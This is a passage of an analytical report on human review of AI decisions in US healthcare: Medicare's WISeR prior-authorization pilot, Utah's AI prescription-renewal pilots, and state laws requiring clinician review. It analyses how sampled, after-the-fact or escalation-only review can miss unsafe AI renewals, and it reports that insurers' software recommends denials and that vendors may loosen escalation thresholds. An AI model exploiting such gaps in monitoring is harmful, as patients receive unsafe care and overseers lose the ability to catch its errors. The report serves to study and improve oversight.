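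CMS states that appropriately licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, so WISeR seems, at least formally, to give clinicians the authority to disagree with the software. But the payment scheme gives companies a financial reason to deny care, because they can collect up to 20% of the resulting savings, according to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records, reports that companies earn nothing from denials that patients overturn on appeal, and that low scores for timeliness and accuracy reduce their payments by only 5% to 10%.

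A company whose payments fell by 10% could recover the money by issuing about 11% more denials that stand, if each saved the same amount. That gives it a reason to deny more, but doesn't prove that any company has acted on it. Whether the clinician feels this pressure depends on how the company pays and evaluates its reviewers. A reviewer whose manager tracks her approvals would feel it, while one on a fixed salary with no targets may never do so.

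Doctors have described denials that a reviewer could have corrected by reading the file. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, an unnamed Arizona doctor recalls being told that his patient was ineligible for a mid-back procedure, when the patient needed a neck injection. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, says he recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer still refused the spinal procedure because of numbness. Some doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled such details. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of this.

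If CMS's rule was followed, a licensed clinician was responsible for both denials, whether software or a person made these mistakes. A clinician who compared the stated reason with the patient's notes should have seen that it was wrong. These are two doctors' accounts of their own cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Approval rates and delays

Approval figures exist for some of the six companies, but they measure different things. Virtix Health, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF's account of the CMS records. Virtix and one other company together denied more than 20,000 requests in that period. The scorecard let outsiders work out how much time each Cigna denial could have received, but they can't do the same for these companies without the number of reviewers.

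Friese told CBS News that Humata gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. That figure leaves out every request the company considers unsupported, so it is not an overall approval rate. Innovaccer, in Ohio, warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Ohio's approvals from that period would not show how well anyone judged the requests.

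Federal and company officials estimated that Cohere Health approved 62% of Texas requests at the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme. Cohere says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. EFF's complaint against CMS also gives a figure of 84% after human review, and about 92% for Medicare Advantage, according to Mondaq. Mondaq's wording leaves it unclear what the 84% measures. If it is the share of all Texas requests eventually approved, human reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first.

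A reversal rate of 84% would be the best sign in any of these three systems that reviewers can change the outcome. But reviewers may often have approved a request only because the doctor had sent a missing document, which would not show they were willing to disagree with the software. The high rate also doesn't show that the remaining 16% of requests deserved refusal.

CMS tells companies to answer requests within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days, according to EFF. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for epidural injections earlier in the year.

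Richard Badalamente, an 88-year-old Washington patient, cares for his wife. His doctor requested a steroid injection in early February, Virtix refused it, and he had the injection in late April, according to Fu (2026), in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. By then he had gone from one cane to two, and then to a walker. Virtix says it decides requests within a few days and that doctors sometimes cause delays by leaving out documents or appealing late.

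Faster decisions would help patients like Badalamente, but a deadline can weaken the clinician's review. A company with too few clinicians can meet the deadline by hiring more or by giving each case less time. CMS can easily see whether an answer arrived within 72 hours, but it needs an audit to find out whether the clinician read the file. If CMS presses companies harder on speed than on accuracy, they may clear the backlog by signing denials more quickly.

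### Why fewer procedures don't settle the question

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured how much the number of billed visits changed in the six pilot states after WISeR began, beyond the change in the rest of the country. Their research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* used data from January 2024 to June 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) gives the results as monthly averages. Visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 109.6, or 15.0%, and visits for the other targeted services fell by 56.3, or 19.5%.

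These figures imply a combined drop of about 166 visits from a baseline of roughly 1,020, or 16%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a drop of about 20% for the targeted services, but that figure matches only the services other than epidural injections. It also reports no significant change in services that did not require prior authorization. This makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the drop, since a general fall in medical visits would have affected those services too.

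The comparison can't show how much AI contributed, because the pilot states got prior authorization, AI and the new payment scheme together, and the other states got none of them. Some doctors may have stopped requesting a procedure because of the paperwork, which would happen even if a person read every request without a computer's help. Others may have received denials that AI prompted. A late decision could also push a visit from May to July, making it look lost in data ending in June.

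Ohio offers a partial test. If Innovaccer approved everything in the first weeks, as it told CMS it would, denials by its software can't have caused any fall in Ohio's visits during those weeks. Paperwork, confusion or delay would be more likely causes. To measure the effect of AI itself, CMS could require prior authorization for all requests in a state and randomly assign each one to a reviewer who uses AI or one who doesn't, with the same criteria, deadlines and pay for both groups.

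The drop in visits also doesn't show how much of the lost care was necessary, and some of it may well have been wasteful. The inspector general had warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, raising "major concerns" about fraud and waste. But Badalamente had been getting injections since 2014, and each usually relieved his pain for about two years. Keith Magnuson, another patient in Washington, offered to pay for his own injection after repeated denials. Neprash said that whether the missed care was wasteful or necessary is "the key question we can't yet answer". Answering it would require an independent review of the patients' records and tracking how those who went without care fared.

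### Data that would show whether the reviewer's judgement counts

Time per case is the simplest measure to collect, especially alongside a record of whether the reviewer opened the patient's notes. It is better at exposing nominal review than at confirming real review, because ten seconds is too short to read a complicated file, but a reviewer may keep a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

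If the insurer assigned requests at random, a large difference between reviewers' reversal rates would show that at least some reviewers were using their judgement. For example, one physician might approve 1% of the requests that the software recommended refusing, while another approved 12%. But these rates wouldn't show whose judgement was better, as with the radiologists who rejected an AI's findings at very different rates.

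A blinded second review can distinguish between these possibilities. A second group of physicians reads the same requests without seeing the software's recommendation or the first physician's decision. Suppose the software recommends denying 1,000 requests, and the first physicians sign 980 of the denials and approve 20 requests. If the second group would have approved 250, the first physicians caught at most 20 of those, or 8%. If the second group would have approved only 25, the first physicians may have caught up to 20 of those, or 80%. Physicians often disagree, so the second group's decisions can't be treated as the correct answers either. But they don't depend on the software's recommendation, and a random sample of a few hundred requests would be enough for a useful estimate.

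In June 2026, members of Congress asked CMS for some of the missing information about WISeR (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). They asked how often a discussion with the patient's doctor led to a reversal, how many of those discussions involved a reviewer in the same or a similar specialty, and how many reviewers were not physicians. The answers would help show whether reviewers were competent to judge the requests. The members didn't ask how long reviewers spend on each denial or how much reversal rates vary among reviewers. HHS OIG has recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. Those data would reveal unusual contractors but not unusual reviewers.

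Outsiders have struggled to get information about these three systems. Cigna's time per case is known from internal documents, UnitedHealth's records on staff incentives are the subject of a court order, and EFF had to sue for the WISeR files. An insurer could publish its median time per denial, the range of its reviewers' reversal rates, and the results of a blinded sample without identifying any patient or doctor.

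## What does review after the fact catch, and what does it miss?

A physician who signs a denial does so before the patient learns the result. Utah regulators are testing an arrangement in which a physician would review a prescription only after software has issued it. In the pilots, physicians first approve every prescription, then review each one after it is issued, and finally review only a sample. The published results for the oldest pilot come from its first stage, so what review would catch and miss in the later stages has to be partly calculated.

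### From approval to sampling

Doctronic, the company in the oldest pilot, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or the bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network whose records show which drugs a patient has obtained, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. Lisinopril is on the list of about 190 drugs, so the woman with high potassium could ask Doctronic for her renewal.

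Under the agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician approves the renewals of the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends the renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter. The agreement requires full review in the second phase, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample.

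Legion Health also renews psychiatric drugs, according to a comparison by the Utah Office of AI Policy, which runs the pilots. Nolla Health's software goes further and writes new prescriptions, though only for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews every case after issue | Final stage |
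|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients (since changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Legion and Doctronic differ more in their conditions for advancing than in their stages. Legion's software must agree with physicians in more than 98% of cases in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's plan lists benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the software, but the list doesn't include minimum scores for passing.

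Utah has since tightened its requirements for Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the Office must still approve the advance. This is an improvement because the original requirement was 250 prescriptions in total across about 190 drugs, an average of 1.3 per drug. The software could have begun renewing some drugs alone before a physician had checked any of its renewals for them. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heart rhythms).

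Doctronic's software was not renewing prescriptions by itself when the company published its results, although reports often describe software in Utah as doing so. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after its partnership with the state began. The pilot's initial term ran to October 2026, and the Office says continuing beyond then requires a new decision. Nolla's pilot started on October 5, 2026, with physicians approving each prescription. Two more pilots approved at that time, August AI's for drug refills and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy, need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

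### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

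State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, a physician was still approving every renewal, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Doctronic also pointed to physician oversight of every first-phase prescription in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

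This was a good answer about the patients using Doctronic in April but a weaker one about later patients, because the board's argument applies mostly to the phases in which a physician would review a renewal too late to withhold the drug. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, took a position that is easier to defend. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe. That would let the first phase continue, during which the evidence can be gathered at little risk.

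The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board and started an independent evaluation of Doctronic. Nolla met the board before its pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### What 91% agreement means

Doctronic's results cover its first five months. Based on the published percentages, the software recommended 720 renewals and escalated 280 of every 1,000 requests. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 655. For the other 65, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still suitable, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed those 65, 97% of the recommended renewals had been judged appropriate by at least one physician.

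The figure could not have fallen, because second physicians could turn objections into approvals but did not review any of the 655 approvals. It would have risen even if they had chosen at random.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of what a second review of all 720 renewals would have found. The second physicians accepted about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals and shared the first physicians' doubts about the other 22. If they were as demanding overall as the first physicians, they would have questioned 65 of the 720, including 43 of the 655 that the first physicians approved. Both physicians would then have approved 612 renewals, or 85%, while at least one would have approved 97%. A patient might reasonably care more about the share that both would approve.

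In slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The same assumption supports this claim, since it implies that two physicians would agree on about 88% of the files. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, and they were judging recommendations the software had already made, which may have influenced them to agree. A fairer comparison would have independent physicians decide each request without seeing the recommendation.

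If the two pilots count agreement in the same way, both 91% and 97% fall short of the 98% that Legion has to reach. Nolla claims more than 96% agreement in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. That rate might be tolerable for an acne cream.

If physicians still questioned 9% of renewals in the second phase, and each of the 1,000 patients received one renewal, they would want more information about 90 renewals after the prescriptions had gone out. Most of those renewals would probably do little harm, because Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases from the pilot's first three months as none, minor, or minor to moderate, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But those ratings, like the second opinions, cover only cases in which a physician had already noticed something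 to dispute.

### Questions that nobody asked

Reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. In a hypothetical version of the lisinopril case, the software asks the woman whether she has had her recent blood tests, and she truthfully says yes. Nobody has told her that her potassium was high, and the software doesn't ask for the number. The reviewing physician reads a thorough interview with a patient who feels well and approves the renewal. The renewal is unsafe, but it is recorded in the results as agreement.

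Reviewing the same transcript a week later, having a second physician read it, or reading more files would not catch this kind of error unless a physician notices that the number is missing and asks for it. Some physicians evidently did ask for laboratory results. The second physicians mostly judged these requests unnecessary, but the published results don't include what the missing tests would have shown.

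The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) listed overdue laboratory work among the reasons a renewal needs a clinician's judgement. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) accepted part of this criticism in a May memorandum, acknowledging that Surescripts records lack laboratory values, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits, which a patient's full medical record may contain. It also conceded that this information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

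The Office nevertheless decided not to require access to the full record. Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their record or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. The Office also argued that the missing results matter less because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

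That last argument is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes lisinopril, metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. In the same memorandum, the Office described kidney tests as relevant to metformin and proposed that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug also on the list, have a blood test on file.

The Office's comparison with ordinary practice is a better argument. Many doctors clear refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent results, and Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill from their own records. A human doctor might therefore have renewed the woman's lisinopril too. But nobody has measured the error rate of either Doctronic or ordinary clinics. The state could do so by randomly selecting 200 renewals from each, obtaining the full medical records with the patients' consent, and asking outside physicians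 which renewals they would have refused. Comparing the two groups would show whether Doctronic's patients were worse off.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find nothing wrong with any of them. If the true error rate were 1.2%, a run this clean would still happen about one time in twenty (0.988 multiplied by itself 250 times is roughly 0.05). So 250 clean cases rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1.2%. The general formula for n clean cases is

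highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

For 1,000 clean cases, the limit is about 0.3%, which still allows 3 bad renewals in every 1,000. For the 100 patients in Nolla's first stage, it is about 3%.

The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for a single drug. If lisinopril accounts for 20 of the 250 prescriptions in its group, and all 20 were fine, its error rate could still be as high as 14%. The drugs in a group may well be similar enough that a good record with one is reassuring about the others, but an error such as ignoring potassium affects only some of them.

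Numerical pass marks have a similar weakness. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 cases, Legion's software can have at most four disagreements. Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. Legion's second stage is a much better test. It allows nine disagreements in 1,000 prescriptions, and this software would produce around 30, so it would almost certainly fail. By then, however, the software would have issued all 1,000 prescriptions to patients.

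Sampling reduces the protection further. Suppose that in one month software issues 2,000 renewals, five of which contain serious errors, and physicians review a random 10%. Each error has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a 5% sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, it is 77%. Physicians also miss errors in files they read. If they missed 30% of them, the same share of rare cancers that radiologists missed in Evans's study, physicians reviewing a 10% sample would find none of the five errors in 70% of such months.

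Sampling is more likely to include an error over a longer period. If five serious errors occur every month, the chance that a 10% sample includes none of them falls to 21% after three months and 4% after six. This makes sampling a decent way for a regulator to learn that something is wrong with the software, but it does little for the patients. After six months, 30 of them will have received a bad prescription, and the sample will have included about three of those cases.

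A regulator could have reviewers see more of the errors, without reading more files, by sampling the riskiest renewals more heavily. Suppose that four of the five errors occur among 100 renewals of the riskiest drugs, such as blood thinners. Physicians who read all 100 of those and a random 100 of the remaining 1,900 would still read 200 files a month, but their sample would always include those four errors. The regulator could still estimate the overall error rate with a simple adjustment, giving more weight to each file from the lightly sampled group. Doctronic's agreement sets the percentage of renewals to review but doesn't require sampling by risk.

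### When reviewers see only the escalated cases

The quarterly analysis of escalated cases is even less informative about unsafe renewals, because the software did not renew any of those prescriptions. The unsafe renewals are among the cases that fell below the threshold for escalation.

Two hypothetical programs each receive 10,000 renewal requests and escalate 2,800. Physicians read all the escalated files and judge 69% of the escalations right and 31% overcautious, the same proportions Doctronic's physicians found. Each program renews the other 7,200 requests on its own, and 7 of the first program's renewals are unsafe, compared with 360 of the second's. If every justified escalation prevented an unsafe renewal, the first program has a sensitivity of 99.6% and the second 84%. The two sets of escalated files could still be identical, so a regulator who reviewed only those files could not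 tell the programs apart.

These files do reveal overcaution, which can push a company toward approving more requests without escalation. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs after seeing which escalations its physicians considered unnecessary. Based on the published figures, those made up about 87 of every 1,000 requests. Approving them without escalation would spare patients a wait, but a threshold loose enough to do that for most of them would probably also let through some requests that should be escalated. Those requests would then be missing from the next batch of escalated files.

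The first phase is the right time to adjust the threshold, because physicians still approve every renewal and can see what a looser threshold lets through. By the third phase, only the monthly sample could show the effect. The Office has welcomed overcaution in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. It also says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less, but each escalation takes a physician's time, and it isn't obvious how an agreement could remove that incentive.

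Adjusting the software also weakens the evidence already collected, because a clean record of 250 renewals applies only to the version that produced them. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned in *JAMA Health Forum*, as TechTarget reports, that once an organisation has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny that the first version received. Doctronic plans to update its AI regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into its training. After a major change, the count of 250 should arguably start again.

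Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every patient interaction for quality and safety. This would cover the sub-threshold cases, and software is good at detecting when another program has skipped a question about pregnancy. But the checking model reads the same transcript, so it would have no access to a potassium result that was missing from it.

### Appeals

When a patient appeals a denial, the insurer also reviews a decision that has already taken effect, but patients choose which decisions are reviewed. In a hypothetical example, an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 115, and the insurer reverses 93. The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that the insurer reverses, is 81%. Because patients chose which denials to appeal, this rate can't be assumed to hold for all 1,000.

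The figures show only that between 9.3% and 97.8% of the 1,000 denials were reversible. If the insurer would have upheld all 885 denials that nobody appealed, 93 were reversible. If it would have reversed all 885, the total is 978.

Patients and doctors presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, which would make unappealed denials sounder than appealed ones. But some people don't appeal because they are ill, don't understand the letter, or have a doctor with no time to help. When Michigan reviewed unemployment fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them, partly because the rules on evidence had changed. These were not medical decisions, but they show that the lack of an appeal can be a poor sign that a decision was right.

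An insurer could narrow the range cheaply by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If it reviewed 200 of the 885 and found 40 that it would reverse, the estimate for all 1,000 denials would be about 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 32%. The reviewers would need to have the patients' notes and be independent of the people who made the first decisions. This would be especially useful for naviHealth's nursing-facility denials, because insurers reversed 97% of those that patients appealed.

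External review by an independent body gives more trustworthy judgements, but on even fewer cases. In the constructed example, 22 patients lose their appeals. If six of them go on to external review and three win, the 50% success rate is based on only six of the 1,000 patients who were denied. The insurer can also concede the strongest cases before they reach external review, so a low success rate there would not show that its original denials were sound.

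Nobody appeals a wrong approval, including a wrongly renewed prescription. The woman with high potassium has no reason to complain, because she got the drug she asked for. Utah relies partly on patients and pharmacists to report problems with the renewals. A pharmacist can send a renewal back to one of Doctronic's physicians, and the agreement requires AI renewals to be labelled, but a pharmacy's own records would usually not include her blood test. About three months after launch, the Office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring about the arrangement at the time, in which physicians stopped renewals they doubted, but it is little evidence about the software alone.

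### When a correction comes too late

Suppose the software renews the woman's lisinopril for 30 days on the 2nd of the month, and a physician reads her file in a monthly sample on the 31st. Even if the physician spots the problem, the woman has already taken nearly all the tablets. With a 90-day supply, the physician could still stop about two-thirds of the treatment. A quarterly review may come after even the longest supply has run out.

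Mistakes in acne treatment are usually less dangerous. Nolla's chief executive says that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which usually fade when they stop using the cream. HealthDay reports that physicians will review second-stage prescriptions weekly, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the review as daily. The difference hardly matters for a mild rash. Nolla's patients also have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and a clinician takes over if they aren't improving. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the company must tell the state about harmful events within 24 hours. High potassium may cause no symptoms until it disturbs the heartbeat, so a follow-up questionnaire would protect the woman much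 less than follow-up protects someone with acne.

The Office says it is less willing to test software where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Doctronic's original list fits this principle only loosely, because it includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause bleeding in the brain that a doctor reading the file a month later cannot undo. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed extra conditions for these drugs, which would move some of the checking back to before the decision. The software would ask about signs of bleeding and planned operations before each refill, and could release the drug only if current laboratory values were on file. Patients would also see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that.

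Waiting for a physician can also harm patients. The Office cites an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes roughly 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. That share is the company's own claim and includes patients who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. Still, if physician approval leaves someone without blood-pressure tablets for a week, the delay belongs in the comparison. The Office doesn't yet have good evidence on the benefits because it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

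In insurance, the value of a late correction depends on what the insurer refused. If it refused to pay for a test that has already taken place, a successful appeal recovers the money, and the patient has lost mainly time. If it refused a treatment, an appeal can't make up for the months the patient went without it. Richard Badalamente, the Washington patient, needed a walker by the time he got his injection. The man with the weak leg may win his scan on appeal and then learn that his nerve damage has become permanent. Appeals are a reasonable safeguard for unpaid bills, but for urgent treatment the insurer needs someone who can override the denial before it takes effect.

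### Knowing how the case ended

A reviewer who looks back may know what happened next, which the original decision-maker couldn't. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If the woman collapses and a physician then reads her file, the missing potassium result may seem glaring. If another patient with an identical file stays well, the same physician may find nothing to object to. The two reviews should reach the same conclusion, because the software made the same decision with the same information both times.

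In Utah's second phase, most reviews would take place after the prescription was issued but before anything had happened to the patient. That could make physicians lenient. The patient would not have complained, and a physician with doubts would have to call her and possibly ask her to stop taking a drug. Before the prescription was issued, the physician would only have had to ask for a blood test. Physicians may therefore agree with the software more often in the second phase than in the first even if its decisions are no better, so a higher agreement rate would not be reliable evidence that the software had improved.

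The state could test for this by mixing in some unissued renewals without telling the reviewers which are which. If they objected to 9% of the unissued renewals and 4% of the issued ones, timing would explain the difference. When something has already gone wrong, reviewers can judge the file before they learn the outcome, ideally among similar files of patients who were not harmed.

Hiding the outcome permanently would be a mistake, however, because it is often the only sign of an error that the file doesn't show. A hospital record of dangerous potassium levels would reveal the error in the woman's renewal after three physicians had read her transcript without finding it. Interval cancers reveal what a mammogram reader missed in the same way. To find such errors, someone would have to match prescription renewals with later laboratory results, emergency visits and deaths. Doctronic plans an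 annual review of clinical outcomes, but it could easily lose track of a patient treated at a hospital outside its network.

### What only a later review can find

Reviewing many cases together has a large advantage over approving them one at a time, because it can reveal a pattern. A doctor who reviews one renewal without a potassium result sees a single gap, which could have an innocent explanation. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 renewals and finds that 60 are for lisinopril or similar drugs, and that 45 of those have no potassium result from the past year. She has found a flaw in the software, even if no patient has been harmed and physicians approved every case. Doctronic's agreement helps with this kind of review because it requires the company to log each decision point in its system and keep the logs available.

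Comparing groups can expose faults in the same way, even when no individual decision looks strange. The software might escalate 28% of requests overall but only 5% of those from patients who use it in Spanish, or pharmacists might send three times as many queries about its renewals after an update as before. Michigan's staff noticed a problem in a similar way, from the number of fraud findings.

This kind of review needs enough cases, so it works badly at the start of a pilot and for rarely prescribed drugs. It also finds only the patterns someone looks for. A third-party team that deliberately attacked Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, but the Office concluded that they were unlikely to affect ordinary users. Several changes to the pilot came from clinicians who read the list of drugs and saw what could go wrong without needing any patient files. Members of Utah's boards of medicine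 and pharmacy raised concerns about heart-rhythm drugs, blood thinners, steroids and diuretics. In response, the Office removed flecainide and proposed tighter conditions for other drugs.

Finding a pattern of errors also helps patients the software has already treated. A doctor who notices one missing potassium result will usually correct one prescription, but a company that discovers in June that its software has been failing to check potassium can search every lisinopril renewal since January, find the patients who still have tablets left, and call them in for a blood test. Utah's agreements require monthly reports and let the state stop a pilot. They would protect patients better if they also required this kind of search whenever a review finds an error that the software has probably repeated.

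## What do laws require of the human reviewer?

Most laws on AI in health insurance require a person to act before a denial goes out, because a later review can come too late for the patient. The laws differ in what they require of that person. A law may require only that a human take part, or it may require a qualified clinician, an examination of the patient's own record, or a judgement independent of the software. A licensed physician who refused a patient's back scan without reading the note from the patient's doctor would satisfy a rule about qualifications but not a rule about reading the record.

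The table compares eight state laws on refusing care as not medically necessary.

| State | Limit on the software | Duty of the person who denies |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | May not rely on a group dataset | Be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's case |
| Arizona | None specific to AI | Review each denial individually, using "independent medical judgment" |
| California | May not "deny, delay, or modify" care | Review and consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
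| Colorado | Denial may not rest "solely on the output" | Review and approve the denial |
| Maryland | May not deny, delay or modify care | Make the decision under the state's existing rules |
| Nebraska | May not be the "sole basis" of a denial | Be a physician, or in some cases a clinical peer, with relevant training |
| Texas | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Make the decision under the state's existing rules |
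| Washington | May not be the only means of denying care | Be a licensed clinician and evaluate the specific clinical issues |

### When taking part is enough

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits an AI-based algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care. Suppose the software recommends refusing a patient's scan, and a physician glances at the recommendation for five seconds and clicks "deny". The insurer could argue that the software wasn't the sole basis because the physician agreed with it. A court might reject that argument, but the clause doesn't specify what the physician has to add.

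Washington's law, in force since June 2026, similarly forbids using AI as the only means of denying care, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, bars denials based only on an AI's output "without human review and approval". Its opening declaration warns against relying on AI without "meaningful human oversight", but the binding clause doesn't define review, so nominal review might satisfy it.

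Washington and Nebraska add requirements for the human reviewer to their "sole basis" rules. In Washington, the reviewer must evaluate the specific clinical issues by reviewing information listed in the law, according to the National Law Review. Nebraska requires a physician to make each denial, or a clinical peer if the person requesting the care isn't a physician.

### Qualifications

Rules about who may deny care predate the current concern about AI. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1120*, an analysis of the state's 2024 bill, notes that existing law already gave decisions on medical necessity to licensed professionals competent to evaluate the clinical issues. The Minnesota Legislature had also required a physician to make every denial for clinical reasons. Such a rule keeps clerks and software from formally issuing denials, but it wouldn't have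 stopped Cigna's batches of denials, because licensed doctors signed them.

The required expertise also varies. In Nebraska, the physician who makes the first decision needs enough training to apply the relevant guidelines, but the physician who hears an appeal must have the same or a similar specialty as the doctor who ordered the care, or have experience treating the condition. The man with the weak leg might therefore have to be refused and appeal before a spine specialist reviewed his case.

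The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires the clinician to be competent to evaluate "any recommendation or conclusion of artificial intelligence" in light of the patient's circumstances. It is the only one of these laws that requires skill in judging the AI's advice as well as the medical question. Its wording also seems to imply that the clinician will start from the AI's answer rather than form her own.

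### Reading the record

California's law is the most specific about what the clinician must examine. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) requires her to decide by "reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and his individual circumstances. The man's leg weakness is one of those circumstances, so a physician who never opened the note would struggle to show that she had complied. The denial letter to his doctor must also name the professional responsible and give her direct telephone number, which makes it easier to find out whether she knew about the weakness.

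California's law bars AI software from denying, delaying or modifying care at all on grounds of medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) makes the law sound weaker than it is by describing it as stopping insurers from using AI as the "sole means" of denying care. The word "sole" doesn't appear in the relevant clause.

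"Delay" is harder to interpret. If software approves most scans immediately but sends the man's request to a queue, he waits longer because of the software's rating. The clause, read literally, might forbid this, but that reading would make it almost impossible for software to pick out cases for a person to review. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the ban but does not settle whether it covers this kind of wait.

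Colorado instead requires the software to base its determination on the patient's history and circumstances, and a clinician to review and approve the denial. Someone must also check the plan's terms of coverage. An insurer could claim to comply if the software processed the whole file and the clinician saw only the software's conclusion. Nebraska's explicit requirement that a physician consider the relevant medical records applies only to appeals. A bill before the Louisiana Legislature would close this gap by requiring a physician who "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign each denial.

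### Independent judgement

Since the end of June 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment", and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". An earlier draft would have banned the use of AI to deny care. The final version never mentions AI, but it covers AI recommendations as well as those from a nurse, an outside contractor or a fixed list of procedures, which the ban would have missed. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 319* will impose a similar duty from January 2027.

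A duty of independent judgement requires more than a "sole basis" rule because it covers how the reviewer reached her decision. The physician who clicked "deny" after five seconds took part in the decision, but she could hardly have formed her own judgement about the man's back. It would be just as difficult to argue that 50 denials submitted in ten seconds had each been reviewed individually. The Arizona law still doesn't specify which documents the director must read, so a director who spent two minutes on a misleading summary might comply.

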